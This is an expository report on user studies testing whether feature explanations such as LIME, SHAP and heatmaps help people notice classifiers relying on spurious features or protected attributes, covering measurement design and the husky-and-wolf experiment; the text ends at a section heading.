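# Feature Explanations and Human Detection of Bias in Image and Tabular Classifiers: What User Studies Show

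## Biased feature reliance and the explanations meant to expose it

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of several classes. It bases its predictions on features, which are the columns of a table or the regions and visual attributes of an image. A feature explanation shows which features drove a particular prediction. Several of the best-known explanation methods date from 2016 and 2017. Their inventors hoped, among other things, that people would use them to catch models that reach right answers for bad reasons. They hoped a user would see, for example, that an applicant's sex had lowered a loan score, or that a photograph's background had determined its label, and would object.

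Researchers have since tested that hope in user studies. The *reviewer* is the person who inspects the model in such a study, and may be a lay person, practitioner or domain expert. The reviewer should find a fault in the model's *feature reliance*, the degree to which changing a feature changes the model's output. A model may rely on a feature that just happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, or on one that predicts well but that a fair decision should leave out.

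### How a classifier comes to rely on a spurious feature

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would sort them by shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons were moved elsewhere in the frame. The training data did not favour shape over position, since both rules fitted the examples. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

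Position in these pictures is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Larger networks also rely on spurious features in photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows and then fail to recognise a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

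Pinning the idea down formally turns out to be awkward. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and puts two conditions on them, where $y$ is the label and $\perp$ stands for statistical independence:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

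In words, the spurious part adds information about the label only during training. Taken literally, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape alone already determines the label there and position adds nothing even in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, so this report has to use the looser wording.

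When a spurious feature and the real one are both available, training seems to prefer the spurious one partly because it is simpler. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case simple enough for proof. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third number matches the label in most examples, a share $1-\lambda$ of them. A two-layer network, trained by small corrections on batches of examples, learns the third number first and exponentially fast. It then gets most examples right by a wide margin, so little error remains to push it towards the true rule. As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the examples where the third number matches the label, and to 0 on the rest.

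The proof covers an extreme case, in which the exceptions become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is fixed, the network eventually also learns the true rule but keeps the spurious one.

The same set-up shows why test accuracy is a poor way to detect reliance on a spurious feature. Developers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, so the exceptions are as rare in the test set as in training, and a model that fails on every one of them still scores $1-\lambda$. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the spurious feature, so this reliance can improve performance on data like the training data. A developer who picks the model with the best test score may therefore pick the most biased one.

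In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained one classifier on raw newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, and another on the same posts after removing many of the words that would not generalise. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on separately gathered web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). One of its cues was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class.

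Reading a sample of predictions is hardly a better check. If the exceptions make up 5% of cases, ten predictions drawn at random will include none of them about 60% of the time. When one appears, the reviewer sees a single mistake that could have many causes. Correct predictions don't help, because a model that relies on grass and a model that relies on cows give the same answer for every cow in a field. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. An ID column looks harmless in a table, and the predictions would have looked excellent, but a list of the features behind each prediction would have included the ID.

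### Protected attributes and proxies

A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. Models learn to rely on protected attributes in the same way they learn to rely on other features. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results per class from an image search engine. In those results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time, mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. They then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, and the network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

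In that example, sex was also a spurious feature, so better test data exposed the model's reliance on it. But sex may predict loan repayment both in a bank's historical records and after deployment, in which case accuracy will not fall on any new sample. The objection to using sex is moral and legal, and does not depend on how well the model performs.

A federal statute sets the protected attributes for US lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule under that statute, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer-credit rights. Of these, a statistically sound credit scoring system may use only age as a variable, and it may not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

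Deleting a protected attribute's column may not remove its influence, because other columns can stand in for it. A *proxy* is a permitted feature that is correlated with a protected attribute and can carry its influence, as occupation can for sex or postcode for race. This definition is statistical and ignores motive, but American credit law currently considers intent. The CFPB's rule, published in April 2026, abandons the older "effects test", under which a plaintiff could challenge a neutral criterion for its unequal results. It now bars neutral criteria only where they act as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging a group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and calls it unclear whether courts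 will agree with the agency. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change that October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A reviewer who finds an accidental proxy in a lending model has therefore identified a real property of the model, but the legal status of such proxies is in dispute.

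### LIME

A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of the most common kinds, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME only has to submit inputs to the model and read the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. It works as follows.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For an image these are *super-pixels*, contiguous patches of similar pixels; for a text they are words. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which parts are present, and the original input is all ones.
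2. Perturb the input by switching off random subsets of the parts. In an image a missing super-pixel turns grey. Ribeiro and colleagues generated 15,000 such variants per explanation in their main simulations.
3. Query the model on every variant $z$ and record its output $f(z)$, for example the probability of "cow".
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
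5. Fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimises the weighted squared error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$ while using at most $K$ parts. A regression technique called Lasso, which drives weak coefficients to zero, selects the $K$ parts, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights.
6. Show the weights $w$ to the reviewer, as signed bars or as highlighted patches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a photograph of a cow in a meadow a 0.9 probability of "cow". Greying out the grass lowers the probability to 0.3, greying out the animal lowers it only to 0.8, and greying out both lowers it to 0.2. A constant of 0.2 plus weights of 0.6 for the grass and 0.1 for the animal fits all four probabilities, and a reviewer who sees those weights should worry that the model relies more on the grass than on the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people this type of patch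 display in their experiment with huskies, wolves and snow.

The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. The presence or absence of patches cannot represent a property of the whole image. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, no super-pixel explains the label. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no short linear formula will describe it well, though the size of the fitting error gives some warning. The weights also hold only for the neighbourhood of one input, so a feature that matters a great deal across the dataset may have little weight in a given case.

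### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different starting point, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players become features and the payoff becomes the model's output. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect knowing only the features in the subset $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

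$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features already known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording the change in expected output when $i$ is revealed, and averaging over every order.

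In an invented example, a loan model uses two features, income and sex. For one applicant, the expected probability of approval is $v(\text{none}) = 0.40$ when neither feature is known, $v(\text{income}) = 0.55$ when only income is known, $v(\text{sex}) = 0.30$ when only sex is known, and $v(\text{both}) = 0.35$ when both are known.

| Order in which the features appear | Change from income | Change from sex |
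|---|---|---|
| income, then sex | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.20 |
| sex, then income | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |
| average (Shapley value) | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The contributions sum to −0.05, the change from the starting value of 0.40 to the final 0.35. A reader of this explanation would see that the applicant's sex counted against approval more than income counted in favour.

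Lundberg and Lee call the resulting scores SHAP values and justify them with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three of these requirements: the scores must sum to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent feature must score zero (missingness), and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows (consistency). LIME also adds up feature scores, but its closeness weights are rules of thumb, so it can violate local accuracy or consistency. Since the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP, one of the approximations, is in effect LIME's regression with closeness weights derived from the Shapley formula.

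The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown, and that choice matters a good deal for proxies. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output over inputs that share the known values, but allow an approximation that treats the features as independent to simplify the calculation. For example, a model might use occupation and ignore sex, in data where the two are perfectly correlated. Suppose the starting value is 0.50 and an applicant gets 0.70. Under the exact definition, each feature receives +0.10 because learning the applicant's sex is as informative as learning the occupation, even though changing the entry for sex would not alter the output. Under the independence approximation, occupation receives +0.20 and sex receives nothing. Each calculation is correct under its own definition, but a reviewer who sees only the second must already know that the innocuous-looking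 occupation feature is linked to sex to recognize it as a proxy.

### Heatmaps for images

The usual feature attribution for an image classifier is a *heatmap*, which colours the regions that most affect the prediction. The oldest common method, from Simonyan and colleagues, uses the gradient. It computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class, and marks the pixels with the largest effect. These maps are finely detailed but, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, nearly identical for different classes. Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops, which requires a separate query for every patch. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse maps that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient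 of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result, often a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, over the photograph.

All of these mark a location, and the reviewer has to interpret it. In the doctor and nurse experiment, the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, but concluding that the model relied on sex required an inference. The pattern of errors and the lopsided search results supported that inference, but the heatmaps alone would also have been consistent with a model that relied on surgical caps.

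A *concept explanation* is meant to close this gap by scoring named or pictured attributes instead of pixels. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) adapts occlusion to do this. The user names a concept, such as "smiling". A second model, trained on images and text together, finds the 50 photographs that show it best and locates it in each one. The method then hides those regions and measures how far the classifier's output falls. If the probability of "male" falls sharply when the smile is hidden, the classifier relies on smiling to recognise men.

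### Faithful explanations, and why people can still miss the point

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually uses. No explanation that a person could read is completely faithful, because the only complete description of the model is the model itself. Selvaraju and colleagues accept a trade-off between faithfulness and legibility. In practice, the claim is that an explanation is faithful enough near a given input.

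The evidence that these explanations identify the features a model relies on is patchy. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read directly, which used at most ten features for any prediction, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features. This is a good result, but large image networks can't be read directly to check an explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their reference and found a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM over 2,510 images, against 0.168 for a gradient method called guided backpropagation. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is far from 1, which would mean full agreement. Tokas and colleagues hid the regions that contain each concept and compared the effects with the scores from TCAV, an early concept method. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.32. They acknowledge that their reference resembles their own technique, so the comparison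 probably favors it, but TCAV's low correlations are still a reason for some caution.

Even if an explanation is faithful, a reviewer may never open it, or may give up on a list of several hundred weights. A lay reviewer may see only a smudge under a heatmap's bright spot where a radiographer might recognise a metal token. Someone may take a SHAP value of −0.15 for sex to mean that sex made up 15% of the decision, or may read the value correctly and think it reasonable for the model to use sex. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, treat comprehension as something to measure separately. They define it as understanding the model's output for a given input, and how strongly and in which direction each feature pushed that output. They cite earlier work in which practitioners misunderstood explanation displays, trusted them too much and explained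 away suspicious results, and a count in which only 22% of explainability tools came with a user study of comprehension. The format of the display also has an effect, even when the numbers behind it are identical.

### Which cases the reviewer sees

LIME, SHAP and the heatmaps explain one prediction at a time, while the fault belongs to the model as a whole. Somebody has to decide which predictions to show. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called *submodular pick*. It begins with a table $W$ that has a row for every explained case and a column for every feature, where each entry is the absolute size of that feature's weight in that case. Each feature $j$ gets an overall importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. For a set $V$ of cases, the coverage is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of them:

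$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\; I_j.$$

The aim is to find the set with the highest coverage using at most $B$ cases, the number the reviewer is willing to inspect. Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard, so a greedy procedure repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most. Because a new case adds less coverage the more features the set already covers (this is what "submodular" means), the greedy set always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

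Consider four loan decisions with all non-zero weights equal to 1. Two depend on income and debt, one on income alone and one on postcode. With a budget of two, the procedure first picks one of the income-and-debt cases. The other income-and-debt case and the income case would then add no new features, so it picks the postcode case next. A random pair would include the postcode case only half the time. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of the two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world. Each version of the display was tested with 100 workers, who each saw six documents. Workers chose correctly more often when submodular pick had selected the documents than when they were selected at random.

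However, coverage counts only the features that appear in the explanations. A spurious feature that is never among the $K$ largest weights has a column of zeros, so the procedure never picks a case because of it. The procedure also treats a feature as covered after one appearance, though a reviewer might need several to see a pattern. For images, the columns of the table lose their meaning, because the third patch of one photograph does not correspond to the third patch of the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by colour or similar properties but left the problem open.

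### From reliance to decision

The hoped-for effect of feature explanations therefore depends on five steps. The model relies on a feature it should not use. An explanation shows that reliance, if it is faithful and covers a case where the feature mattered. The reviewer notices, which means correctly identifying the feature and not merely feeling that something is wrong. Noticing changes how much the reviewer trusts the model, and that trust affects decisions such as whether to follow a recommendation or deploy the model.

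A study that measures one link does not establish the others. Reviewers can become suspicious of a model without finding its fault, or raise a *false alarm* by judging a sound model to be biased. Their *stated trust*, the confidence they report in ratings, can also differ from their *reliance on the model*, or how often they follow its recommendation. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted a model's advice while distrusting it.

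## Measuring whether a reviewer has noticed the bias

If 45% of the people who inspect a biased loan model say it treats women unfairly, that figure alone doesn't establish that any of them noticed the bias. Some may distrust every algorithm that decides on loans. Others may have taken a hint from the question, or spotted a pattern in the predictions without looking at an explanation. Researchers can separate these possibilities mainly by choosing which groups to compare and which answers to count.

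### The comparisons a study needs

Researchers need to know what the model relies on to mark a reviewer's answer right or wrong. Planting a bias in the training data is not enough, because the trained network may ignore it. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) changed one attribute of their synthetic images at a time and recorded how often the prediction flipped. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) chose the model's rule themselves. Their model predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else will pass.

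Testing an unbiased model as well as a biased one shows how many people would voice suspicion even without bias. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. The algorithm used the applicant's sex in half of the scenarios. Among people who saw Shapley values, 55% criticised the decision when the algorithm used sex, but 44% criticised it when the algorithm ignored sex, since people tend to complain when they are refused a loan. With about 100 people per scenario, the gap of 11 points could be chance (p = 0.1). A table of the points awarded for each feature produced a clearer gap, 51% against 35% (p = 0.02). Correll and colleagues showed every participant the biased model, so they can compare displays but can't tell how many people would have suspected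 bias in an unbiased model.

Reviewers may also find a bias from the predictions alone. Sixt and colleagues mention Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users found to favor white faces by looking at its output. To measure what explanations add, a study therefore needs a group of reviewers who work without them. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the LIME experiments on text classifiers had no such group, so participants might have picked the better newsgroup classifier just as often without explanations.

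Seeing any explanation can also change people's behaviour, by making them look longer or by making the model seem to have reasons. Researchers can control for this by giving one group an uninformative explanation. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave one group maps of what stands out visually in a photograph, computed without using the model. In the husky and wolf task, this group predicted the model's answers about as well as people who had no maps (61.4% against 62.9%). Extra attention therefore can't explain the gains from real heatmaps in the same task.

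*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a similar control for written explanations. Participants judged the size of a model's error using a text about that prediction, a text about another prediction, or no text. Their accuracy was 47.9%, 45.8% and 45.0% respectively, with no real difference between the conditions. Average confidence was 3.95 with the matching text, 3.90 with the mismatched text and 3.81 with no text, although the rise for the mismatched text was borderline (p = 0.051). *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites earlier work in which empty explanations made people agree with a classifier more often than no explanation did. Researchers who compare real explanations only with no explanation may therefore attribute to the content an effect that any text would have had.

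Showing the same people both versions can also distort the results. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which participants always saw a set of cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have improved the second round. Asking people the same question twice also suggests to them that their answer should change. The original husky and wolf study has this weakness because it asked about trust before and after the explanations. Using separate groups avoids the problem but requires more participants, since each person no longer serves as their own comparison. Researchers who can't recruit enough people can at least shuffle the order and change the material. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), each participant saw four types of explanation in random order, each about a different disease and a differently named model, and the researchers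 checked that scores did not rise during the session.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the answers about the biased model with those about the sound one. Flagging the biased model is a *hit*, passing it is a *miss*, and flagging the sound model is a false alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes the same bookkeeping for explanations in recommender systems. The usual measure of how well people tell the two cases apart is

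$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false alarm rate and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, sound and biased models each give the reviewer a varying amount of evidence of bias. The two amounts follow bell curves of equal width, and $d'$ is the distance between their centres. A reviewer flags a model when the evidence passes some threshold. A more suspicious reviewer has a lower threshold, which raises hits and false alarms together and leaves $d'$ where it was.

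In this invented example, four separate groups of reviewers each judge one loan model:

| Display | Flag the biased model | Flag the sound model | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 15% | −0.126 − (−1.036) = 0.91 |
| With explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78 |

The reviewers became more suspicious of both models but no better at telling them apart. If the researchers had tested only the biased model, they would have reported that explanations raised detection from 45% to 70%. To measure the reviewers' threshold for flagging a model, *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives the formula $\beta = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]\;d'\right)$. Values above 1 mean that reviewers are reluctant to flag, and values below 1 mean that they flag readily. Here $\beta$ falls from about 1.70 to 0.90.

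The drop in $d'$ isn't good evidence of harm either, because with 100 reviewers in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.27, twice the size of the drop. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 needs an adjustment because its $z$ is infinite. The usual adjustment replaces 0 with $0.5/n$ and 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of reviewers the rate is based on. If none of 20 reviewers raises a false alarm, the adjusted false-alarm rate is 2.5%.

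A similar pattern occurs in real data. In the image study by Sixt and colleagues, 82% of people who saw counterfactual explanations (images changed to show what would alter the prediction) correctly called the animal's colour relevant, compared with 59% of those who saw only sample images sorted by the model's output. But the counterfactual group also wrongly called the background relevant more often, at 21% compared with 4%. Treating colour as the signal and background as the noise gives a $d'$ of roughly 1.73 for the counterfactuals and 1.96 for the sample images.

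### Questions that supply the suspicion

Asking reviewers "Is this model discriminatory?" prompts them to suspect bias, so some who hadn't noticed it may answer "yes." If 20% of reviewers have noticed the bias and a quarter of the others also answer "yes," the researcher will record a detection rate of 40%.

The closest evidence that wording can make people suspect bias comes from a study of warning labels, not questions. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), participants chose between two investment models. One paid men and women equally, and the other paid more on average but favoured one sex. With plain bar charts, 38.0% chose the fair model. This rose to 54.2% when a warning above the biased model said that it was unfair to a specific gender. It fell to 25.4% when the same warning appeared above the fair model, even though the chart underneath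 showed equal returns for men and women. A question asserts less than a warning, so its effect is presumably weaker.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), however, cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. This is reassuring about differences between groups but less so about the percentage who noticed the bias, since a leading question could add the same number of "yes" answers from people who hadn't noticed it to every group, leaving the difference unchanged.

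Asking an open question first and a direct one later is safer. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) did not mention fairness until participants had judged ten loan applicants. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead showed 70 human resources employees and job seekers a dashboard of fairness scores for a job-matching algorithm. They asked each participant to choose an attribute and name the group that experienced the most bias on it. Forty-two named the right group. But the question assumed that the algorithm was biased, so the study could not measure how many people would have reported bias in a fair one. The dashboard also made the worst scores visible at a glance, and participants' performance on a test of how well they understood the scores did not predict whether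 they answered correctly.

### What to count as noticing

The outcome measures in this field differ in how easily someone can score well on them without having identified the feature.

| Measure | What the reviewer does | How someone could do well without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reasons | Writes what seems wrong with the model | Hardly, if raters insist on the right feature |
| Naming attributes | Marks listed attributes as relevant or irrelevant | By guessing, since each has two options |
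| Predicting the output | Says what the model will answer on new cases | By giving the true answer, if the model is usually right |
| Willingness to deploy | Says whether the model is fit for use | By rejecting every model |
| Fairness rating | Rates how fair the model is | By thinking all such models unfair |
| Stated trust | Rates confidence in the model | By distrusting algorithms in general |
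| Following the model | Makes decisions with the model's advice in view | By overruling it for unrelated reasons |

Free-text answers come closest to measuring whether a reviewer has noticed the bias, but the result depends heavily on what the raters accept as noticing. Correll and colleagues found that 12 of the 28 people who saw the barest display of the bar exam model mentioned a problem with race or gender. Across all 83 participants, however, three people partly understood what drove the predictions and nobody gave a fully correct account. The rate for the barest display is therefore 43% if raters accept a mention of a race or gender problem, and zero if they require a fully correct account.

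Two raters should code at least some answers independently, because they have to interpret what people wrote. Researchers usually report the raters' agreement as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Verheyden and colleagues reached 0.871 on a tenth of their open-ended feedback before one person coded the rest. Sixt and colleagues reached only 0.545 and 0.643 in their two studies when deciding which participants had misunderstood the task, and settled the disagreements by discussion. Free text also favours people who like writing, so Alqaraawi and colleagues counted each kind of feature as a share of everything a participant mentioned.

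Giving participants a list of attributes removes the need to interpret their answers. Sixt and colleagues asked participants whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system, which let them count both hits and false alarms for each person. But the list may suggest an attribute that a participant would never have thought of unprompted.

Prediction tests measure whether people can use what they have learned. Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test, in case a map gave the answer away. They also chose husky and wolf examples so that the model got half of them wrong, which meant that recognising the animals didn't help. Their Utility score divides the resulting accuracy by that of people who trained without explanations. Prediction tests work well when one crude feature determines the model's output, as snow does for the wolves. With an ordinary network, people can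 notice relevant features without becoming much better at predicting the output. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed 64 people examples of a network's output and gave half of them heatmaps to work with. Features that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the features the heatmap group mentioned, against 54.6% in the other group. Yet the heatmap group predicted the network's output on new images only slightly better, at 60.7% against 55.1%, and was no more confident. Someone who knows that ears matter still can't tell from that whether the network will recognise a particular cat with one ear out of frame. Some participants may also have mentioned features just because the maps highlighted them.

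Willingness to deploy a model depends both on whether users notice a bias and on whether they think it matters. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, users called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts saw an explanation of a model and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Their answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Misleading explanations that left them out led experts to trust a model that experts rejected when they saw how it worked. Willingness to deploy in such a study is therefore poor evidence that the model is unbiased, though a refusal may be good evidence that someone saw the word "race".

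Fairness ratings have a similar problem. *Explaining Models* (2019) reports that they depend partly on people's existing views of algorithms and of using a particular feature. A reviewer who sees what the model uses and doesn't object to it will rate the model as fair, and the study will count that reviewer as having missed the bias.

Stated trust and behaviour are even less direct measures of whether a reviewer has noticed bias. Gaba and colleagues measured trust through investment choices because earlier research had found only a weak correlation between people's stated trust and their behaviour. Goyal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to recognise direct gender bias in a loan model, but those people's decisions became less fair. People also follow models to save effort. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025),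 a study of predictive policing, 12 of the 180 participants said they just accepted the answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking it was too much work.

Agreement with the model can also be a coincidence, if the reviewer would have made the same decision alone. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, therefore asked people to decide before and after seeing the model's suggestion. When the suggestion contradicted their first decision, people switched in 42.9% of cases. The switching rate is a much better measure of influence than raw agreement, although people may be less willing to change an answer they have already given.

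### How many reviewers

Noticing is usually a yes-or-no outcome, which carries little information per person. Suppose that researchers expect explanations to raise noticing from 45% to 65%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a rise and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The standard approximation for each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.475}{0.04} \approx 93.1,$$

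so each group needs 94 reviewers. If a fifth of the answers turn out to be unusable, as in the larger study by Sixt and colleagues, the researchers should recruit 118.

That covers only the biased model. To show that explanations raise suspicion of the biased model more than of the sound one, the researchers must compare two differences, so the calculation must include the random error of all four groups. If false alarms stay at 15% throughout, the bracket grows to 0.73 and each group needs 144 people, or 576 in all. Adding a third display with an uninformative explanation brings the total to 864.

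Few studies are that large. Correll and colleagues had 27 or 28 people per display. With 28 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the share who notice the bias rises from 45% to about 79%. A finding of "no significant difference" from a study of that size does not rule out a useful effect or a harmful one.

### Whether reviewers read the explanation

All of this assumes that people in the explanation group looked at the explanation. Spillner and colleagues made the same assumption in a study where participants predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check elsewhere in the study missed it.

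Spillner and colleagues first took this to mean that hardly anyone had engaged with the task, but then found that the quick decisions were no worse. Of the final answers given in under two seconds, 75.1% were right, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because easy cases need less thought. Participants seem to have skipped explanations when they saw no reason to read them. They took about half as long over the second decision when the model agreed with their first one, and in the case with the hidden instruction the model had agreed with everybody.

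This habit makes bias harder to detect. A model that relies on grass to identify cows still gets most cows right, so the explanations that would expose the bias mostly accompany predictions nobody feels a need to question. If reviewers miss the reliance on grass, the heatmap may have been unclear, or they may not have looked at it. Only a measure of engagement can distinguish these two possibilities.

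Time on task is the easiest measure to record, but it is a fairly crude guide to whether a reviewer has noticed the bias. Verheyden and colleagues found that it was the main predictor of who identified the most disadvantaged group. Clicks and hovers did not predict understanding, and someone who hovers over a score may be either curious or confused. Asking people whether they understood isn't much better, since participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores ($\rho = 0.26$).

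Comprehension questions give firmer evidence, and Sixt and colleagues used them most thoroughly. Participants watched three tutorial videos, took a test after each and had to leave if they failed the same test twice. People who pass such screening are probably more careful than those who would meet the explanations at work. Exclusions after the task can also distort the comparison between groups. Sixt and colleagues removed 9 of the 80 people who saw plain images and 21 of the 80 who saw concept explanations because of their written answers. Some of those 21 may have written confused answers because the explanations confused them, in which case removing them would make the explanations look better than they were.

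## Heatmaps and visible biases: the husky and wolf studies

The best-known evidence that explanations help people notice a bias is a small experiment in the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers therefore knew what the model relied on before they asked anyone to find it.

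The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten test photographs with the model's predictions and no explanations. The model got eight right, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three raters read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

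Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3.

### How much the totals can support

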